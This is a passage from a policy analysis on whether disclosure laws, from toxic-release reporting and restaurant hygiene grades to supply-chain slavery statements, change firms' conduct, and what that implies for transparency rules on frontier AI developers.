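The developer's reward depends on what the audience believes. In this invented example, each point of quality the audience believes the developer has is worth $10 million in sales, investment and easier relations with officials. Before its next release, the developer can add one real point of safety for $4 million. If the audience could see *q* directly, the developer would spend the $4 million and earn $10 million.

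Good and bad developers can all state that they apply appropriate safeguards, so the audience learns nothing from the statement and assumes every developer is at 50. A developer that improved from 50 to 51 could only publish the same statement again. Improving would earn it nothing, so it keeps its $4 million.

**Developers report a broad band.** Let "low" mean below 40, "medium" 40 to 60 and "high" above 60. Developers in the medium band average 50 and those in the high band about 65. A developer that moves from 59.5 to 60.5 raises the audience's estimate by about 15 points, which is worth $150 million. One that moves from 50 to 51 stays in the medium band and gains nothing. Only about 5% of developers are within a point of the next band, so very few would profit from a one-point improvement. A developer that plans several releases ahead might find it worthwhile to cross a whole band.

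**Developers report a noisy test score.** The score equals *q* plus a random error. A sensible audience doesn't take the score at face value, because a high one may be partly luck. It moves its belief only part of the way from the average towards the score, and the developer earns the same fraction of the value of any real improvement:

share earned = Var(*q*) / (Var(*q*) + Var(noise))

If the noise has a variance of 300, the share is 100/400, or 25%. A score of 70 moves the audience's belief only from 50 to 55. One extra point of real safety is worth $2.5 million to the developer, which is less than it costs. If the noise has a variance of 100, the share is 50%, and the same point earns $5 million, which is more than it costs. With these costs, the developer stops improving once the variance of the noise passes 150.

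| What the developer discloses | Earned by one extra point of safety | Does it pay at a cost of $4 million? |
|---|---|---|
| A statement anyone can make | $0 | No |
| One of three bands | $0 for most, about $150 million just below an edge | For about 5% of developers |
| A test score, noise variance 300 | $2.5 million | No |
| A test score, noise variance 100 | $5 million | Yes |
| A test score, noise variance 25 | $8 million | Yes |
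| The exact value of *q* | $10 million | Yes |

An exact number from a poor test can therefore have no more effect on the developer's decision than boilerplate. Running more tests helps, though much less if they share the same blind spot. The average of four tests with independent errors, each with a noise variance of 300, has a noise variance of 75. That raises the share to 57% and makes the improvement worth $5.7 million.

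Another response to noise is to report what the firm did instead of how things turned out. *Designing Quality Certificates*, by Hui, Jin and Liu, studies eBay's 2016 decision to drop most customer reports from its top-seller badge and add direct measures of sellers' conduct. Customer reports are closer to what buyers care about, but luck affects them, which may discourage sellers from making an effort. The equivalent for AI would be to disclose which safeguards a developer runs and how long testers spent attacking them. These measures are easier to obtain than the chance of a catastrophe, but further from what the public wants to know.

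The case for broad bands is stronger when participation is voluntary. *Coarse Grades* shows that a pass-or-fail certificate can give the public more information than exact scores, because mediocre firms are more willing to apply when a pass groups them with better ones. This could matter for voluntary schemes such as the EU Code, but it matters less under the state laws, which developers can't avoid by declining to apply.

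### When a vague promise pays

A developer that must follow its own framework has a reason to word it vaguely, and the same model can be used to work out when that reason outweighs the benefit of a precise promise. Suppose the developer is considering a promise to delay any model that scores above a stated danger limit. The promise would raise the audience's belief by 0.4 points, worth $4 million. There is a 20% chance that the next model will exceed the limit, and the delay would then cost $30 million. If the developer releases that model anyway, it has an 80% chance of paying a penalty. A vague promise would earn nothing extra, but nobody could prove that the developer had broken it.

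If the model does exceed the limit, the developer will choose whichever is cheaper, the delay or the expected penalty. Before it makes the promise, the expected cost is therefore:

chance of exceeding the limit × the smaller of (cost of delay, chance of penalty × penalty)

The developer gains by promising vaguely whenever this cost is greater than the value of the exact promise, here $4 million.

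With a penalty of $1 million, the expected cost of the exact promise is 20% of $0.8 million, or $160,000. The developer makes the promise, collects the $4 million and breaks the promise if keeping it would mean a delay. An audience that foresaw this would give the developer less credit. With a penalty of $50 million, breaking the promise would cost $40 million on average, so the developer would accept the $30 million delay instead. But the expected cost of the promise is then 20% of $30 million, or $6 million, which is more than the $4 million it brings in. The developer therefore makes a vague promise instead, so the higher penalty changes the wording of its framework without making any release safer. The developer switches from the exact promise to the vague one when the penalty reaches $25 million.

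A heavier penalty can therefore backfire when the law lets developers choose how exact their promises are. If the law required the exact promise and kept the $50 million penalty, the developer would delay the dangerous model. The maximum fines in the state laws are closer to the $1 million case, although legal costs and bad publicity would add to them.

A right to revise the promise gives the developer a third option, which is to replace the limit before release. Suppose this costs $2 million in bad press. The exact promise then costs at most 20% of $2 million, or $400,000, even if the penalty is $50 million. The developer has little reason to be vague, but the promise is unlikely to stop it from releasing the model.

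### Effects inside the firm

The audience in the model is more capable than the audiences in the experiments. It interprets disclosures correctly and rewards safety in proportion to it. The model also leaves out the chance that a developer will improve its test score instead of its safety, and it treats the developer as one decision-maker who already knows everything relevant. Real companies have managers who have never examined some of their company's risks, and a duty to disclose can make them do so even if no outsider reads the result.

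Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman argue in *Disclosure* (2014) that disclosure often changes the discloser more than the reader. They call this the telltale heart effect, after Edgar Allan Poe's story about a murderer who believes others can hear his victim's heart beating. The American rule on hazardous chemicals, for example, appears to have influenced employers' decisions more than workers'. Fung and colleagues report that when a law made chief executives sign their companies' toxic pollution reports, some told researchers they had paid attention to the total for the first time. Managers who already wanted a change can also use a new disclosure rule to argue for it.

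Disclosure can also make the discloser behave worse. Loewenstein and colleagues describe "moral licensing", in which advisers who have disclosed a conflict of interest feel freer to pursue their own interests. A developer that has published its risks might similarly feel it has done its duty by warning people.

The chemical and pollution rules both made firms find out specific facts, such as the hazards of a substance or the quantity released, so they are weak evidence that a categorical requirement would have the same effect. A closer comparison is an American rule that made companies explain why their board's leadership structure suited them. In a survey of directors by the accounting firm PwC, reported in Fortune's *Do disclosure rules actually work?* (2010), 10% said the disclosure had made their board rethink the structure. Only 1% planned to separate the roles of chair and chief executive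 soon, and another 2% planned to when they next hired a chief executive. The other 7% planned no action.

Those answers concern intentions, and many of the boards may have had no good reason to change. Still, the answers suggest that a duty to explain can start a discussion in some firms and change a decision in a few. Among frontier developers, the effect is likely to be largest at a company that crosses the computing threshold for the first time, because it may have to put somebody in charge of the subject, and that person may discover that nobody has run the tests.

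## Evidence from laws that require measured results

Many older disclosure laws make firms publish measured results, such as the pounds of a chemical they release or the number of safety citations they receive. Economists have tested whether firms improved after these laws took effect. Most of the tests use difference-in-differences, which takes the change among firms that face a new rule and subtracts the change over the same years among similar firms that don't. This removes the effect of anything that affects both groups equally, such as a recession. The method fails if the two groups would have changed by different amounts even without the rule, and most disputes about these studies concern that possibility.

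### Toxic releases

Since 1987 the Toxics Release Inventory has required American factories to report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures for each plant. Reported releases fell by almost half over roughly the first decade, which made the inventory a standard example of disclosure that works.

The fall is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule applied to large plants across the country from the start, which left no obvious comparison group. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, which would have cut some pollution anyway.

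The figures are also incomplete. A plant generally has to report a chemical only if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. Suppose a plant processes 26,000 pounds of a solvent and releases 2,000 pounds. The next year it processes 24,900 pounds and releases 1,950. Its releases have fallen by 2.5%, but it no longer has to report them, so the public total drops by 2,000 pounds.

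Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, used Massachusetts data to estimate that as much as 40% of the apparent decline there may have come from plants that stopped reporting because they had dropped below one of these thresholds. Even on that estimate, most of the decline was real, but this doesn't show that disclosure caused it.

### Drinking-water reports

The evidence on drinking water is better because the rule treated suppliers differently according to their size. In 1996 Congress required every community water supplier to write an annual report on any violations of federal standards and any contaminants detected, including those within legal limits. Suppliers with at least 10,000 customers had to mail the report to them. Those with 501 to 9,999 had to publish it, for instance in a local newspaper, and the smallest only had to provide it on request.

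Bennear and Olmstead's *The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008) compared large and small water suppliers in Massachusetts, using data on 517 systems from 1990 to 2003. Before large suppliers had to mail reports, they violated the standards about once every two years. The mailing requirement cut their violations by 30–44%, and the more serious health violations by 40–57%.

Bennear and Olmstead later repeated the test nationally with Baker in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (2023), using records on 46,900 water suppliers from 1990 to 2001. They matched each supplier above a size limit with a similar one below it. Suppliers that had to publish their reports committed about 33% fewer health violations than they otherwise would have, and the effect lasted through all four years of data after the rule began. Mailing the reports or posting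 them online had no consistent extra effect.

The national effect disappeared when Baker and colleagues left out suppliers with more than 10,000 customers and allowed for a curved relationship between size and violations, so larger suppliers may account for much of it. The records are also imperfect, since government auditors estimated that states correctly reported only 76% of health violations to the EPA.

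It is also unclear why suppliers improved. A household can't switch to another water company, and it uses so little of its tap water for drinking that buying bottled water barely affects the supplier's sales. In the Massachusetts study, Bennear and Olmstead leaned towards political pressure as the explanation. They doubted that suppliers had learned anything from the reports, because suppliers already had to report the same violations to the state.

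Using the national data, Baker and colleagues favoured the explanation that operators learned and improved their processes, which the earlier account had doubted. They reasoned that if political pressure were the cause, the effect should vary with customers' income, education or politics, and they found no consistent sign that it did. Neither study observed what happened inside the suppliers, so both reached their conclusions by ruling out alternatives. Managers may simply have paid more attention to figures they already knew once customers could see them.

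### Publicity for facts that were already public

A disclosure law usually both produces new information and draws attention to it. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required owners of American mines who were registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include the mines' safety records in their financial reports. Anyone could already look up those records on a government website, so the law drew attention to them without producing new information.

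Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) compared mines owned by SEC-registered companies, which had to make the new disclosures, with other mines. Citations and injuries each fell by about 11% at the SEC-registered companies' mines. Mines report their own injuries, so the drop in injuries could reflect underreporting, but government inspectors issue the citations. Christensen and colleagues also found signs that productivity declined, which suggests that the companies gave up some productivity to improve safety.

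The audience was probably investors. Companies must tell them promptly when an inspector issues an imminent-danger order, which requires workers to leave a hazardous area. An early version of *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?* reported that such an announcement reduced a company's market value by 0.39% on average.

The timing of the law leaves some doubt about whether the disclosures themselves improved safety. In April 2010, three months before Dodd-Frank passed, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. The mine's owner, Massey Energy, was a listed company. After the disaster, other listed owners may have had more reason than private ones to improve safety, even without the new disclosures.

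Publicity can also come from the government. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, began issuing press releases about employers with large fines. Its regional offices used a cutoff, typically $40,000, so two employers with almost the same fine could get very different publicity. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared workplaces near an employer just above the cutoff with workplaces near one just below it. A press release led to 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement.

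This is the largest effect in any of these studies, and the comparison is unusually clean because employers on both sides of the cutoff had been inspected and fined. But the effect came from publicising violations that inspectors had found and documented, and a law that relies on companies to describe themselves produces no such findings.

### Greenhouse gases and fracking

The American Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has required thousands of industrial facilities to measure and report their emissions since 2010. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) found that facilities cut their emissions by 7.9% after the data became public. Measuring emissions without publishing the data did not seem to reduce them.

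Tomar attributes the cuts to benchmarking, in which a facility uses its peers' figures to judge its own performance. Firms seem to have cared about the comparison because they worried about future climate legislation. In a post on a Columbia Law School blog, Tomar contrasts this with the mine-safety results, which are consistent with greater scrutiny from investors. The finding on measurement is also in tension with the water study, in which internal learning seemed the most likely explanation. However, that study couldn't test measurement on its own, because water suppliers had measured their contaminants for years before the reports began.

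A second study of the same program, which covers facilities that emit more than 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, found a serious loophole. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, by Yang, Muller and Liang, compared power plants that had to report their emissions with plants that didn't. The reporting plants cut their emission rates by 7%, but there was no reduction across all the plants each firm owned. Firms with both kinds of plant appear to have shifted emissions to the plants that didn't have to report.

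The United Kingdom has required listed companies to report their greenhouse-gas emissions since 2013. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared these companies with other European firms and found that their emissions fell by about 8%, with no significant change in gross margins. An earlier version of the paper estimated a fall of 14–18%. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) estimated that the same law reduced emissions by about 16%. Both studies found that emissions fell, but the size of the estimate depends on researchers' choices.

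Researchers could check the effect of fracking disclosure rules without relying on companies' own figures. Fracking means pumping water, sand and chemicals into rock to release oil or gas. From 2010, a number of American states began to require energy companies to disclose the chemicals they used in each fracked well. In *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure*, Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon used samples from rivers and streams to measure salts typical of fracking pollution. They compared the readings before and after the rules took effect, using places that the rules didn't affect as a baseline.

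Salt concentrations fell after the fracking disclosure rules began. Some of the drop came from less drilling, but most came from less pollution per unit of oil or gas. Companies also used fewer toxic chemicals and had fewer spills. Bonetti and colleagues found evidence that public pressure contributed. However, some states tightened other fracking rules in the same years, so the effects are hard to separate completely. The disclosures were also incomplete because companies could withhold chemicals they claimed as trade secrets.

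### Restaurant hygiene grades

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens over three evenings. A month later, Los Angeles County passed an ordinance that required restaurants to display a grade card in the window. Inspectors had scored kitchens for years, but restaurants had not posted the results at the door. The rule took effect on 16 January 1998, although each of the county's 88 cities could decide whether to make display compulsory.

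*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Hygiene scores had not affected restaurants' revenue before, but with the cards an A brought in 5% more revenue than a B. Inspectors might have become more generous once a bad grade could hurt a business, so higher scores didn't prove that kitchens were cleaner. Jin and Leslie therefore also examined hospital admissions, and estimated that the cards cut those for foodborne illness by 20%.

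This result influenced both policy and the theory of disclosure. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grading after the original study appeared, and that officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the debates the researchers identified. Fung and colleagues relied only on the Los Angeles evidence when they presented grading as a model.

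Ho and colleagues initially believed that restaurant grades worked. They were designing a randomised trial of grades for Seattle and the surrounding King County, and planned to use hospital admissions as a main outcome. They calculated that admissions varied so much by chance that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect. To find out why Los Angeles had looked so different, they collected far more data, including hospital records from 1983 to 2009 and salmonella reports going back to 1964.

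### The salmonella outbreak

The longer records showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history struck the south of the state in the years before grading began, while Northern California largely escaped. Investigators traced much of the outbreak to a single large egg ranch, and egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter safety procedures. Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of the state using data that began in 1995, just after the peak, so Los Angeles was bound to improve by comparison as it recovered from the outbreak.

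Orange County, just south of Los Angeles, had a similar outbreak but did not grade restaurants. Its rate of reported salmonella fell 41% in 1998, from 20.3 to 12.0 cases per 100,000 people. In Los Angeles, which introduced grades that year, the rate fell 20%, from 20.0 to 16.1.

Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test. They put the other Southern Californian counties into Jin and Leslie's statistical model as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, although none had. The model estimated an effect there too, statistically indistinguishable from the one in Los Angeles.

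### The missing term in the model

The original model had a second fault. Jin and Leslie used other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, as an extra comparison, on the theory that restaurant hygiene shouldn't affect them. The calculation needs four changes, each measured from before 1998 to after it:

effect = (foodborne illness in Los Angeles − foodborne illness elsewhere) − (other disorders in Los Angeles − other disorders elsewhere)

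Their model, however, used a single trend for foodborne illness and other disorders outside Los Angeles, although foodborne illness was falling there and the other disorders were rising. The table shows how much the single trend affects the results when the rest of Southern California is the comparison area. The changes are in logarithms, so −0.20 is a fall of about 18%.

| Change after grading began | Original model | With separate trends |
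|---|---|---|
| Foodborne illness, Los Angeles | −0.20 | −0.19 |
| Foodborne illness, rest of Southern California | −0.05 | −0.19 |
| Other disorders, Los Angeles | +0.09 | +0.08 |
| Other disorders, rest of Southern California | −0.05 | +0.09 |
| **Estimated effect of grades** | **−0.28** | **+0.02** |

The totals differ slightly from the sums of the rows because of rounding. The original model shows a 24% fall in illness, while the corrected one shows essentially no fall.

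When Ho and colleagues corrected only the model, keeping the rest of California as the comparison area and the original list of diseases, the estimate for compulsory grades shrank from −0.31 to −0.20 but remained statistically significant. The effect disappeared when they also changed the comparison area to Southern California or added campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning that the original list left out.

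### What remains of the Los Angeles result

In their 2019 reply, Jin and Leslie maintained that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California. They accepted that the fall was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that grading might also have benefited neighbouring counties.

Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that the spillover would have to cover ten counties and more than 55,000 square miles. It would also have to be instant, because the decline appeared across the region in the first quarter of 1998, when inspectors could not yet have visited most of Los Angeles's roughly 20,000 restaurants. The outbreak is the more convincing explanation, because illness had been falling since 1994.

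The reanalysis leaves open whether grades had a health benefit. In the corrected model, the margin of error for compulsory grades runs from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 22%, so the data are too noisy to rule out a useful effect, or even one close to the original claim. Ho and colleagues also did not revise the findings on inspection scores and revenue, so the grades may well have changed where people ate and how restaurants prepared for inspections.

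Later evidence from New York has a similar problem. The city had scored restaurants on a points system since 2005 and began to post letter grades in 2010. Firestone and Hedberg's *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA* (2018) found that salmonella infections then fell 5.3% a year faster in the city than in the rest of the state. But when the city introduced the grades, it also changed how often it inspected restaurants and increased the risk of fines. In a separate comparison, infections fell almost as fast in the surrounding counties (7.5% a year) as in the city (8.8%). Firestone and Hedberg suggest that commuters benefited from cleaner restaurants in the city, but a regional trend would also explain the similar declines.

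The best evidence that restaurants themselves responded comes from San Francisco, where researchers worked with the city and the review site Yelp. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. A warning on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received one were less likely to receive another.

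*Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease* (Jones, Pavlin and colleagues, 2004) examined 167,574 inspections in Tennessee. Restaurants that had outbreaks of foodborne disease had scored no worse on average than those without outbreaks, and none of the twelve most common violations was a critical hazard. Publishing such scores could give restaurants good reason to improve them without making customers much safer.

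### What the successes share

Apart from the Toxics Release Inventory, where the cause of the decline is uncertain, these laws share three features. They concern something countable, they cover many firms that do much the same thing, and someone who sees the figures can act on them. Frontier AI has each of these features only in part.

| Regime | What people can count | Comparable firms | Who could act |
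|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking water | Breaches of legal limits | About 46,900 suppliers | Suppliers' managers, local voters |
| Mine safety | Citations and injuries | Other mines | Investors |
| Workplace safety | Violations and fines | Local employers in the same industry | Workers, local press |
| Greenhouse gases | Tons emitted | Thousands of facilities | Managers of peer facilities, legislators |
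| Fracking | Chemicals in each well, salts in rivers | Other wells | Residents, campaigners |
| Restaurant grades | Inspection points | Over 20,000 restaurants | Diners |
| Frontier AI | Test results and incidents | About a dozen companies | Officials, staff, press |

The three features don't guarantee success, since restaurant grades have all of them and their health benefit remains unproven. The regimes for water suppliers, mines and employers had a further advantage because these groups were already subject to legal safety standards, and the published figures showed who had broken them. The state AI laws set no maximum level of danger for a model, so a disclosed test result can show that a developer has exceeded a limit only if the developer has set one in its own framework.

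The studies also don't show how much of the effect a vaguer rule would have achieved, because their comparison groups are firms that didn't have to disclose or whose figures got less publicity. Water suppliers of every size, for example, had to compile the same measured results. The studies are still good evidence that exact disclosure can change conduct.

### Where frontier AI differs

The small number of developers makes benchmarking harder. A power company can compare its plant with hundreds of others, while a frontier developer has perhaps a dozen rivals, whose models and customers differ. Having so few developers would also make it hard to detect whether a law had worked. If twelve developers each averaged one reportable safety incident a year, and a law cut the rate by a third, about the effect that Baker and colleagues estimated for drinking water, the yearly total would fall from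 about 12 to about 8. But even without the law, chance would produce 8 or fewer incidents in about one year out of six. Researchers would need roughly five years of data from before the law and five from after it to have even a 50% chance of distinguishing the improvement from chance. They would also have to assume that nothing else about AI had affected the number of incidents in that decade.

A mine regulator can see whether fewer miners get hurt this year than last, but the most serious AI harms are too rare to track that way. Disclosures therefore have to rely on substitutes such as test results, staff hours spent trying to break a safeguard, or smaller incidents. The Tennessee inspections show that a plausible substitute can fail to predict the harm. Researchers discovered that failure only because restaurants had enough outbreaks to compare with their inspection scores, and the same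 check for AI would require many catastrophes.

Developers could also shift risk out of public view, as the power companies seem to have done with their emissions. If public reports discouraged releases, a developer might keep a dangerous model for internal use, for which the state laws require only confidential summaries. The published record would improve while the company's total risk stayed the same or grew. A developer could also avoid a transparency report by training a new model with slightly less computing power than the legal threshold, just as a factory can stop reporting a chemical to the Toxics Release Inventory by using slightly less of it.

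Frontier AI also lacks an agreed unit of risk. A ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whichever plant emits it, so readers can add up and compare emissions figures. If one AI developer reports that jailbreaks succeed 2% of the time and another reports 4%, the second may have worse safeguards, or it may have hired better attackers, given them more time or counted partial answers as successes. Benchmarking developers against such figures could reward the one that tested least.

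This is probably the easiest gap for legislators to narrow, since they can't create more developers and shouldn't wait for more disasters. They could have an independent laboratory run the same tests on every frontier model, with the same number of attempts and the same definition of success. Developers might then train their models to pass those tests, so the laboratory would have to keep changing them while keeping results comparable from year to year. It would also have to keep its testers consistent. In the Tennessee data that Jones and colleagues studied, individual inspectors' average scores ranged from 69 to 92.

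## Evidence from laws that require statements on listed topics

Some laws give firms a list of topics and let them decide what to write about each. The state AI laws' requirements for frontier developers are much closer to this than to rules that make factories report their releases in pounds. Some firms publish nothing, some publish a statement with no useful information, and some change what they do. Researchers can count missing and empty statements by reading websites, but fewer studies measure changes in conduct because those happen in suppliers' factories or boardrooms.

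### California's supply-chain law

California had passed a law much like SB 53's framework clause fifteen years earlier. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger signed the California Transparency in Supply Chains Act in September 2010, and it took effect on 1 January 2012. It covers retailers and manufacturers that do business in the state and have more than $100 million in annual worldwide receipts. Each must state on its website "to what extent, if any," it acts against slavery and human trafficking in its direct supply chain, under five headings:

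- checking the supply chain for the risk
- auditing suppliers
- requiring suppliers to certify that their materials comply with the law
- holding its own staff and contractors to a standard
- training employees and managers

The Act doesn't require a company to do any of these things. Samuel (2016), in *Human Trafficking, Corporate Liability, and the Courts*, points out that a company can comply by stating that it has no policies on the subject. Caterpillar, Hyundai Motor America and Krispy Kreme did roughly that. All three reported that they made no effort to evaluate and address the risks, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Supply Chain Transparency Laws*. The words "if any" made this easy to admit, and the admission is more informative than a paragraph about a company's values. SB 53 has no such wording, so a developer that does very little is likely to write something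 vague.

Many companies published no statement or an incomplete one. In *Five Years of the California Transparency in Supply Chains Act* (2015), KnowTheChain, a project that monitors forced labour, examined 500 companies that it believed the Act covered. Only 31% had a statement that met all the requirements, and 53% covered all five topics. The marking was generous, because a statement could get credit for describing general management practices without mentioning slavery. The sample was also favourable, because the researchers found some of the companies by looking for published statements.

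The state did little to help companies comply or to enforce the Act. The attorney general can seek a court order that makes a company publish, but can't fine it under the Act. Official guidance came out in April 2015, more than three years after the Act took effect. *California Enforces Supply Chain Disclosure Law* (Navarro, 2015) reports that the attorney general wrote to more than 1,700 companies to ask whether they complied, while KnowTheChain reports that about 2,600 received the guidance. The state never published its list of companies, so an outsider who found no statement on a company's website couldn't tell whether the company was breaking the law or exempt from it.

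Large retailers did better at publishing statements, but most of their statements gave little detail. In the first ten days of January 2012, Birkey and colleagues (2018, *Mandated Social Disclosure*) read the websites of 105 publicly traded retail chains with stores in California. Eighty-seven had published a statement, and 78 of those statements addressed all five topics. The researchers gave one point for general treatment of a topic and two for extensive treatment, so a statement that covered every topic in general terms scored 5 out of 10. The 87 statements averaged 5.67. Fifty gave no extensive detail on any topic, eight gave it on audits, and only four gave it on all five topics.

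Those statements date from the first days of the law, and companies may have improved them later. But most companies covered only the listed topics, as one would expect from a categorical requirement. Clothing and shoe retailers, which had faced the most criticism over working conditions, were more likely to publish statements and wrote more. Since the statute was the same for everyone, this suggests outside pressure affected the content more than the statute did.

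The Act was meant to inform shoppers, but they seem to have had trouble using the statements. In experiments for *The Limitations of Supply Chain Disclosure Regimes*, Chilton and Sarfaty (2017) found that a nationally representative sample of Americans rated statements that reported weak checks on suppliers almost as highly as those that reported strong ones. They give several reasons to expect this: the statements don't concern particular products, a company's procedures are a poor guide to how workers fare, and the risk varies greatly between industries. They concluded that such laws would probably do little to reduce abuses.

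### Evidence that companies changed their suppliers

That conclusion follows only if shoppers are the people who have to respond. The main contrary evidence is accounting researcher Guoman She's *The Real Effects of Mandatory Nonfinancial Disclosure* (2022), which found that covered companies checked their suppliers more and that the suppliers' conduct improved. *Power to the Stakeholders*, the University of Hong Kong's summary of the study, puts the improvement in suppliers' human rights performance at 15%. Suppliers also committed fewer violations of labour law. Some companies dropped bad suppliers, and others started to buy from good ones.

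Guoman She compared companies that the Act covered with companies that it didn't, before and after it passed. It is hard to tell which companies the Act covered, because "doing business in California" is a broad legal test and the official list is secret. Yu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs and Vertical Integration*, follows and describes Guoman She's method, which counts a company as covered if its headquarters or legal home is in California, or if more than a fifth of its factories or subsidiaries are there. Guoman She also used how often a company's annual report mentioned California.

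The result is open to doubt because about 230 of the 282 covered companies in Yu's sample had their headquarters in California, so the test mostly compares Californian companies with the rest. If Californian companies became more careful about suppliers after 2010 for some other reason, such as pressure from local customers or staff, that change would look like an effect of the Act. The method also puts some companies in the wrong group. For example, a chain based in Arkansas with hundreds of Californian shops has to publish a statement but could count as uncovered. This would normally make the effect look smaller than it was.

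The improvement probably occurred because organised groups used the statements. The effects were stronger at companies that campaign groups monitored, those with more socially minded institutional investors, and those whose suppliers operated in countries with a high risk of labour abuse. The University of Hong Kong summary attributes the improvement to the common list of five topics, which made it easier for these groups to compare companies, and says that companies acted early to avoid public criticism. It is less clear why the effect would depend so much on outside scrutiny if location in California alone explained the result.

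Yu gives an example of how laws requiring a statement could lead shareholders to demand more from a company. In 2018 KnowTheChain gave Amphenol, an electronics company, 9 points out of 100 for its efforts against forced labour and said that it complied with neither the Californian nor the British law. Shareholders then proposed greater transparency, so that investors could judge whether the company was dealing with the risk. The laws required only a statement, while the scoring system came from campaigners and the proposal came from shareholders, who had a vote.

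Consumers also filed lawsuits in 2015. One consumer sued Costco and its Thai seafood supplier, alleging that Costco knew of slave labour in its prawn supply chain and hadn't told customers. But Samuel reports that the lawsuits made clear that the Act requires companies to report their efforts, not the individual cases of slavery they find. A company could therefore describe its audits and leave out what the auditors found.

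Yu found another change that the legislature probably didn't intend. After the Act passed, covered companies became more likely to buy businesses in their supply chain, mainly upstream. The chance of such a purchase in a given year rose by 1.4 percentage points, against an average of 3.0%. Other kinds of acquisition showed no similar rise, which is evidence against a general boom in Californian deals. The companies also had fewer suppliers afterwards. Again the effect was concentrated among those most exposed to lawsuits, consumers, campaigners and activist shareholders. Owning a factory gives a company more control over it, but doesn't guarantee that its workers are better off.

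Other research suggests that companies can respond in worse ways. *Migration of Global Supply Chains*, a conference paper on mandatory environmental and social disclosure, found that companies in countries with such rules later chose more new suppliers from places with weak enforcement and little public information. Kalkanci and Plambeck argue in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Costs and Benefits of Supply Chain Transparency* that a mandate can deter companies from learning about their suppliers, because they would have to disclose what they learned. They think a mandate works if suppliers' harms also carry high enough penalties. Guoman She found improvement without legal penalties, so the threat of bad publicity may have partly substituted for penalties at companies with an attentive audience.

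### The British version

Section 54 of the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 copied the Californian idea and broadened it. ACC Docket's *Complying with Transparency Requirements in Procurement and Avoiding Legal Pitfalls* explains that the section applies to companies in every industry with revenue of at least £36 million. It requires a new statement each year, which the board must approve and a director must sign.

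The British duty is even weaker on content. A company must either describe the steps it has taken or say that it has taken none. The Act lists topics that a statement "may" cover, including the company's policies, its checks on suppliers, its training and how well its measures work, but does not require any of them.

An independent review of the Act by Frank Field, Maria Miller and Elizabeth Butler-Sloss estimated in 2019 that about 40% of eligible companies were not complying at all. It also found that many companies that did publish statements treated the duty as a formality. The reviewers recommended making the topics compulsory, ending companies' option to report that they had taken no steps, creating a central register and introducing stronger penalties. The government opened a register in 2021 but made its use voluntary. In 2024 a House of Lords committee concluded that the UK had fallen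 behind countries that require companies to investigate and address abuses.

Removing the "no steps" option would stop companies from openly doing nothing, but unless the law also required them to act, some would presumably publish a statement with no substance instead of admitting they had taken no steps. Neither review measured working conditions at suppliers before and after the Act, so the reviews are evidence of poor publication but provide little evidence about conduct.

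### Measuring how specific a risk statement is

American company filings allow a more precise test of how useful specific wording is to readers. In 2005 the SEC required companies to describe in their annual reports the most significant factors that make them risky. Companies can meet this requirement using only general statements, and critics soon called the result boilerplate.

Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, measured the specificity of companies' risk disclosures with software that recognises and counts mentions of people, places, organisations, percentages, sums of money, times and dates.

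specificity = number of such items / total number of words

The invented sentence "In 2025 we bought 62% of our chips from Acme in Taiwan" would score 0.33, because it has four items in twelve words. "We depend on a limited number of suppliers for important components" would score zero, and thousands of other companies could use it unchanged. The average risk section scored 0.054, or about five items per hundred words, lower than the rest of the annual report. To check the measure, the researchers had accounting students rate a sample of 95 risk sections. The students' ratings correlated reasonably well with the software's scores, at 0.51, but there was still plenty of disagreement.

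The measure is useful for comparing thousands of documents but much less useful for judging a single one. A sentence that gives the founder's name and the date of incorporation scores well even though it contains no information about risk, while a firm promise to cancel a release if a model fails a defined test might score zero. The formula also can't detect a false number.

### How readers respond to specific wording

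Hope and colleagues applied the formula to 14,865 annual reports filed from 2006 to 2011. Share prices moved slightly more, in either direction, when the risk section was more specific. A typical increase in specificity (one standard deviation) was associated with an extra 0.08 percentage points of movement over three days, compared with an average movement of 4%. Trading volume rose by about 2%. Among the specific details, sums of money and dates mattered most.

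The researchers tested whether companies that write specific risk sections are simply the kind whose reports move markets. They compared each company's 2006 score with the market's reaction to its reports from 2001 to 2004, before the section was compulsory, and found no link. This suggests that investors were reacting to the text.

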